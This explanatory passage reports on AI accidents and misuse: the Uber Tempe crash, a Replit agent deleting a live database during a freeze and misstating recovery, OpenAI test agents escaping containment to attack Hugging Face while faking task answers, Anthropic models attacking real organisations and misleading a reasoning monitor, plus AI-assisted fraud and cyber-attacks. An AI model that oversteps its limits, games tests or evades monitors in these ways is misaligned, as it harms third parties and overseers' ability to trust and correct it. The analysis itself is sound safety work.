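Suppose a fault leads to a dangerous action in 1 of every 100 tasks. An automatic safeguard misses 1 in 10 of those actions, and a human supervisor misses 1 in 10 of what gets past the safeguard. Multiplying the three rates gives 1 accident in 10,000 tasks. But a supervisor who relaxes because the safeguard nearly always works might miss half of what gets past it, which would raise the accident rate to 1 in 2,000.

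Even the lower rate matters when a system does a lot of work. If p is the chance of an accident in one task, the task goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one accident is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 1 percent over 100 tasks, 10 percent over 1,000 and 63 percent over 10,000. Someone who gives a system 100 tasks will probably never see an accident, and a tester who runs 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. A provider whose customers run a million tasks a day should expect about 100 accidents a day. To keep the chance of any accident in 10,000 tasks below 1 percent, the provider would have to reduce the risk per task to about one in a million.

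The formula assumes that tasks fail independently, which is often wrong for software because every copy has the same faults. Suppose a bad update goes out on one day in 100 and makes 1 task in 100 go wrong that day, with no failures on other days. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. But on any given day, a company that runs 10,000 tasks now has a 99 percent chance of no accidents and a 1 percent chance of about 100. A record without accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if failures were independent.

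### The human supervisor in Tempe

Companies often rely on a person to catch what the system misses. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

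The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was some 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and could have stopped in about 30 metres of hard braking. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops.

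The Volvo's built-in emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. That left the operator, who had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road and was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the footage that showed whether they were paying attention.

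Telling people to concentrate does not solve this problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them with little scrutiny, and that the better a system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. After watching a car handle a thousand crossings correctly, an operator has learned that watching rarely makes a difference.

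### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Many drivers now supervise their own cars in much the same way, because driver assistance systems steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after identifying 467 crashes that fitted patterns it was concerned about. In at least 13 crashes, people died and the driver had apparently misused the system, for example by not paying attention. The agency concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for how much Autopilot allowed drivers to do.

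These counts do not show how dangerous Autopilot is, because they leave out how far people drove with it and how often they would have crashed without it. But in 2024, research on other carmakers' systems by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group funded by insurers, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, have a much better record. In a 2025 study, Kusano and other researchers at Waymo, the largest US operator, compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. The company later reported 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, based on 127 million miles up to September 2025. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar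 reduction in injury claims.

Waymo has a stake in these results, and comparing them with human driving requires estimating how many minor crashes people do not report. But those estimates would have to be very wrong to cancel a gap of 80 or 90 percent. There is less evidence on deaths because they are rare. US drivers have about 1.2 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. The results also cover only Waymo's cars in the places where it operates, so they are poor evidence about a competitor that has just started.

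Robotaxis also fail in ways that an experienced driver probably would not. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually the right thing to do after a crash, but she was trapped underneath and it dragged her about six metres. Shared software can also repeat an error across a fleet. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. But shared software also means that one correction can fix every car at once, whereas human drivers don't automatically learn from each other's mistakes.

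### Agents with access to live data

An agent's user is often less able to intervene than the operator in Tempe was, because the agent may finish many steps before anyone looks. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

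Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent wrote that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". It also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Until then, the main protection for the live data had been an instruction, which a language model may fail to follow. If the agent had had no access to the live database, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data.

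People who have never used an agent can also suffer from its mistakes. In 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent had an engineer's elevated access, skipped the requirement for two people to approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed how staff had set up the access controls rather than the AI.

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public collections into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. All 12 occurred both when users took part in every step and when agents worked mostly alone, but the failures took different forms when agents had more independence. In some of the high-autonomy cases, the harm reached outsiders, nobody could undo the action, or supervision had lapsed while the system still seemed to be working. Public collections favour cases that reached the press,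 so they cannot show how often such failures happen. The incidents do show that an approval step is not enough if the person approving cannot see what the agent is about to do.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym and got past the restrictions that should have kept them off the internet. The intrusion counts as an accident because nobody at OpenAI directed it, though it would have been a crime if a person had done it on purpose.

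OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the timeline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an early alert, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the two companies worked out what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
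| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the affected system and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
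| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

OpenAI took eight days from the first break-in to notice suspicious activity and another day to connect it with Hugging Face. Hugging Face was faster and detected the intrusion with its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). OpenAI had the warning signs it needed in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

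The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and access to the company's messaging platform. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account on another service that OpenAI has not named. They gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

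The test is part of the explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let the agents work on them for far longer than its products allow. Its training had taught models to keep going and had sometimes rewarded cheating, but it had given them too little reason to stop and report that a task could not be done.

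The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Forlini reports that they counted 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack. By then the agents could already produce an answer to any task without solving it properly. METR and Redwood found that the agents spent most of their effort making those answers look legitimate, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. According to OpenAI, its version of that software did not check how an agent reached its answer, so the attack could not have improved any score.

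The 1,200 agents also show why the formula for independent risks can mislead. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but once they could exchange messages, any agent could use what another had discovered. One agent wrote that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but this did not protect Hugging Face from the hundreds that carried on.

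OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that its models had been misaligned, meaning they had acted against their developers' wishes. It also accepted that the test had lacked many of its products' safeguards. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, but had not applied it to this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, an alert that staff judged severe on 27 June might have ended the test.

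### Anthropic's incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own past hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth. In each test, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected by mistake.

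| Model | What was affected | What the model did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | One company's passwords and a database with several hundred rows of live data; the model also deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, and further systems at a security company | Repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, and continued |
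| An internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Continued after failing to abort the task |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the first three cases the next day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The earliest of these cases dated from April. Neither of the two organisations it could reach at first had noticed anything. The fourth case, from January, was not found until August, because the first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed a set of records. Anthropic then searched 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but the search depended on Claude's ability to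 recognise a problem, and Claude belongs to the same family as the models it was checking.

The false tip to the police was a milder case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting that it might know something about a case. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates to 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

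The spam filter worked as a safeguard, perhaps by luck. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude got around limits on websites or tools, some on US government sites. Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. It attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company said it was changing its training, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

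### Misconfigured tests or misaligned models?

Anthropic has given two explanations of the break-ins. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models had instructions to attack a target, and on this account they treated real companies as part of the exercise because they believed Anthropic's false assurance that nothing around them was real.

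In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now described two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, which meant reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The second was recklessness, which meant continuing with a task even when this could cause harm.

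The best evidence for the change came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the recorded events and altered what it could see. If the model was attacking because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs that the situation was real should have reduced the attacks. They made little difference to Mythos 5, which acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise it as real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, already treated the company as real, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

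The research model, which had seemed the best behaved, looked worse after these experiments. In July, Anthropic had presented the model's decision to stop the attack as a hopeful sign. But when researchers reran the events, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Other reports also give the first explanation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured tests, but it appeared before the revised account. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* was written with knowledge of the revised account and still stressed that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is correct, since the connection was already open, but it explains only how the models reached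 the internet, not why they went on attacking companies once they were there.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute helps to separate the two explanations, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Liu and Gold report for CNN that it used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code. A faulty connection cannot explain these actions. The institute's choices still mattered, since it gave a model without its usual safeguards both a hacking task and internet access. It no longer enables internet access by default.

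Both explanations can be true. Anthropic believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the test machines had been properly isolated, or if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that their targets were real. If the connection was the main problem, isolating the tests will solve it. But if the models were too ready to do harm to finish a task, similar accidents could happen wherever an agent has legitimate internet access, as most useful agents do. The British test and the false tip both point to the second possibility.

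The size of that risk outside testing is much less clear. The worst cases involved models that had been told to hack something and lacked the safeguards of the public versions, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models also did better in a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so neither figure is a measure of how often this would happen in the real world.

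A commentator quoted in Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* argues that people should expect such results when they give an AI a goal and let it choose the means. Better instructions would probably have helped, since Anthropic's did not specify which systems the models could attack. But instructions cannot list every harmful shortcut, so developers also need models that stop when a task has no acceptable solution.

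Safeguards that depend on a model's own account of its actions can also fail when that account is wrong. When Anthropic tested new software that reads models' reasoning after the event, it caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. In the earlier arithmetic, multiplying the two failure rates would understate the risk, because this safeguard fails at the same time as the system it checks. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access, and that ends the task and alerts a person if it detects either.

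### The Minab school strike

AI's role is harder to establish in the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that helps identify targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It cites press reports in which US officials blamed the school attack on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

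Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

AI could have contributed even though a human made the final decision, just as the operator's control of the brakes in Tempe did not rule out a fault in Uber's software. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so each target may have received more time than that, but at this pace it matters how long the reviewers had. If an old database recorded the building wrongly, officers working without AI might have made the same mistake, though perhaps with more time for someone to notice it. To settle whether AI contributed, investigators would need to publish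 what the system showed about the school, how old that information was, and who saw the warnings before the strike.

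## Misuse: fraud, cyber-attacks and other deliberate harm

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, or deliberately attacking one. This excludes the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody had ordered it.

### AI as a tool and AI as a target

Some people use a working AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones someone's voice, while others attack the system itself, for example to make a bank's fraud detector fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* lists attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, and malicious use under a separate heading. The two need different defences because a provider can refuse to serve a fraudster, but when a system is attacked, its provider or deployer is a victim and has to protect its data, model and software.

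Attackers may corrupt the data a model learns from, give it misleading inputs, or steal the model or the private information it holds. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 recorded attacks. About 54 percent exploited weaknesses in the model, 35 percent in the data, and 11 percent in how the system was deployed. Many attacks go unreported, so these shares may not hold for attacks in general.

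In 2016, Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Hostile users sent it abuse, and within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, so Microsoft took it offline. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *What should we know about AI risks?* lists Tay under faulty training rather than attacks. Both labels fit, because the users corrupted the chatbot on purpose and Microsoft had released it in a form that made this easy.

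### Expected harm and uplift

The harm to expect from misuse depends on how often people try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does:

Expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Uplift is the increase in someone's chance of success from having AI help. Suppose scammers make 1,000 attempts a month and 1 percent succeed. AI then doubles the success rate and cuts the cost of each attempt so much that the scammers make five times as many.

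| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| More convincing attempts only | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Cheaper attempts only | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| Both | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |

If each success costs a victim $2,000, the expected harm rises from $20,000 to $200,000 a month. The higher success rate alone would have added 10 successes, and the extra attempts alone would have added 40. An experiment that only compared success rates with and without AI would not measure the larger effect of the extra attempts.

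Lower costs can also make a crime worth attempting. Suppose a scam call costs $30 in wages and 1 call in 100 brings in $2,000. The average call earns $20, so the scam loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $1 a call, the scam makes a profit of $19 a call, even though the calls are no more convincing.

The three factors can affect one another. People who get five times as many scam calls may become warier. If the success rate fell to 0.2 percent, 5,000 attempts would produce the same 10 successes as before.

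Security specialists use a similar formula: risk = threat × vulnerability × impact. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains why Anthropic instead adds such factors when it scores the people it catches misusing Claude. Multiplying would give a score of zero to someone who has written working malware but has no known victims, even though investigators would want to know about that person. Adding the factors is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but estimating total harm requires multiplying them.

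### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count complaints that mentioned AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives over 22,000 such complaints and $893 million in losses. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 1,008,597 internet crime complaints in total. Those that mentioned AI made up about 2 percent of complaints and 4 percent of losses.

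The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. AI may make scams more lucrative, but the type of scam also matters. Investment scams, which tend to cost each victim a lot, accounted for 71 percent of the AI-related losses but only 41 percent of all losses.

The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI use only if they notice it, which is harder when a fake is convincing. However, some complaints may overstate AI's role, for example if a fake investment scheme merely advertised an AI trading tool. This was the first count, so it can't show a trend.

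AARP, which represents older Americans, attributes $352 million of the AI-related losses to older adults. In one kind of scam, the caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative who urgently needs money. However good the imitation, the person called can expose it by hanging up and calling the relative's usual number. Companies can use the same check for large payments. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI) of colleagues.

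Other frauds rely on volume. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters, and users had to pay to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters run by Claude talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. To match that output, the studio would have needed about 210 people, each writing 100 messages an hour for eight hours every day.

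The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the apps seem genuine. Users who never found out they had been talking to a machine had no reason to complain to the FBI, so fraud of this kind may be badly undercounted even if it reaches many people.

Financial losses also leave out most of the harm from sexual deepfakes. In 2023 schoolboys in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew, and a youth court later sentenced 15 children to a year's probation. In January 2026 British and EU regulators opened investigations into X after users got its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexual images.

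Making such pictures used to take photo-editing skill. With a suitable app, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the number of victims depends mainly on how many people try. The pictures can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are fake. Reliable totals are hard to compile because some victims never learn the pictures exist and others are too ashamed to report them.

### Cyber-attacks

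In November 2025 Anthropic announced what it believed was the first documented large-scale cyber-attack carried out without much human involvement. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

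The attackers chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Claude then examined the targets' systems, found weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. If staff time had limited the group, it could now attack five to ten times as many targets. But Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so someone still had to check its work.

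Anthropic is the main source for this account, and it can see only what people do with its own products. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used no more attack techniques than dozens of attackers they rated as medium risk. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out one step after another and decide what to do next.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that year to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures may not apply to attackers in general. About 69 percent of the account holders used AI to prepare attacks by helping them develop tools or other resources, while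 6.5 percent used it to spread through a network they had already entered.

Anthropic's 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents revised its malware whenever security products began to recognise it. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to detect their tools, because building new ones took time, but AI makes that delay much shorter.

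Criminals have adopted similar methods. Anthropic describes several data thieves, probably linked to a collective called ShinyHunters, who threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid. They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At another company, they used a single stolen login token to gain full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says campaigns like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

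Official assessments became more urgent during 2026. In April the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the newest models could reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit a software flaw from months to hours. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform both attack and defence within months.

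At the start of November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though AI was uncovering many more. Three weeks after its prediction, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both observations can be true, because attackers who start using AI for attacks they would have made anyway increase the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total.

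The second warning supports the idea that cheaper attempts are a large part of the problem. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and had lowered their costs. The attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker would lack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not to change attackers' goals. In December the agency used stronger language in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

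### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

Language models answer many written questions about biology better than experts do, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with laboratory work in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

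Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

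The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were counted. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more members of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI could have hindered participants slightly or helped them substantially.

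The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models in the trial are also out of date. They often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research, but it can no longer say this of its current models. Users may also have become better at working with AI. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues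 warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

On the other hand, the trial made some things easier than they would be for a criminal. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Commercial products would also have blocked some of their questions. The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a current model.

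Even a small amount of help from AI matters in biology because an attack could do so much damage. Suppose ten groups each attempt an attack that would kill a million people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected death toll is 10,000. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the expected toll rises to 14,000. A trial of 153 people would probably be too small to detect an effect of that size.

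Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries. The cases show that researchers in places where Anthropic offers no service make some effort to use its models, but not that anyone has built a weapon with them.

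### Persuasion

Fraud, propaganda and recruitment by spies all depend on persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

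| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after training against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

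The AI was more persuasive than trained debaters mostly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Persuaders changed more minds in conditions where they made more claims, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at telling when a partner's claims were false.

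Even when slowed down, the AI matched some of the world's best debaters, and software can hold thousands of such conversations at once. For mass persuasion, that scale may matter more than the AI's lead in any single conversation.

When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By then AI also had no detectable effect on new donations. A small lasting shift could still matter in a close election, and a scammer only needs the effect to last until the victim pays. But the participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters.

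Persuasion becomes misuse when someone uses it to deceive or take advantage of people, as with the dating apps. The charity experiment is an example of persuasion that isn't misuse.

### Refusals, monitoring and restricted access

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate software that blocks dangerous exchanges. These safeguards work best when a request is clearly harmful. Anthropic's filters reliably blocked the types of virus research they were built to catch, so one scientist spent weeks using weaker models, which mostly provided clerical help. But many harmful projects consist of requests that look innocent. In the dating fraud, each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. Claude refused when Iranian security units openly asked it to profile people, but it helped write much of their surveillance software.

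Stricter filters would stop more of these projects, but would also block more legitimate work. A security engineer may need to understand an attack to stop it, and research on toxins has led to medicines.

Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic found the dating network and the espionage campaigns this way, banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with other companies or the authorities. But a ban often comes after much of the damage is done, and it may not last. One group that gave virus researchers covert access to Claude was back within days. A consultant used Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant's account could not shut the system down because it ran on local computers with a different model.

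Monitoring also requires companies to keep and examine records of what customers do, which some customers have good reasons to refuse. Anthropic argues that providers should keep some records and check who their users are before offering advanced help with biology.

Companies can also limit who gets their strongest models. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws, to selected technology companies and security agencies through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also lets verified defenders do security work that its filters would otherwise block. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its most capable models, those in the Fable and Mythos classes. That is encouraging, but fewer people had access to some of these models, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected. The cases also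 show how much harm people can do with less capable models. Restricting access also has drawbacks, since a small hospital's security team may find it harder to qualify than a large software company does.

Downloadable models are the hardest to control. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't monitor its use or take it back, and the user can remove its safeguards. These models also have large benefits. They are cheap, researchers can study them, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. But the NCSC lists cheap, capable downloadable models among the reasons that attacks now cost less. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading commercial ones, so restricting a new ability only gives defenders some time to prepare before attackers get it too.

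Copying may shorten that time. Anthropic accuses Alibaba and other Chinese companies of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Training this way can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic has the best access to the evidence, but it also competes with these companies and so has an interest in the accusation.

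### Do the same abilities help defenders?

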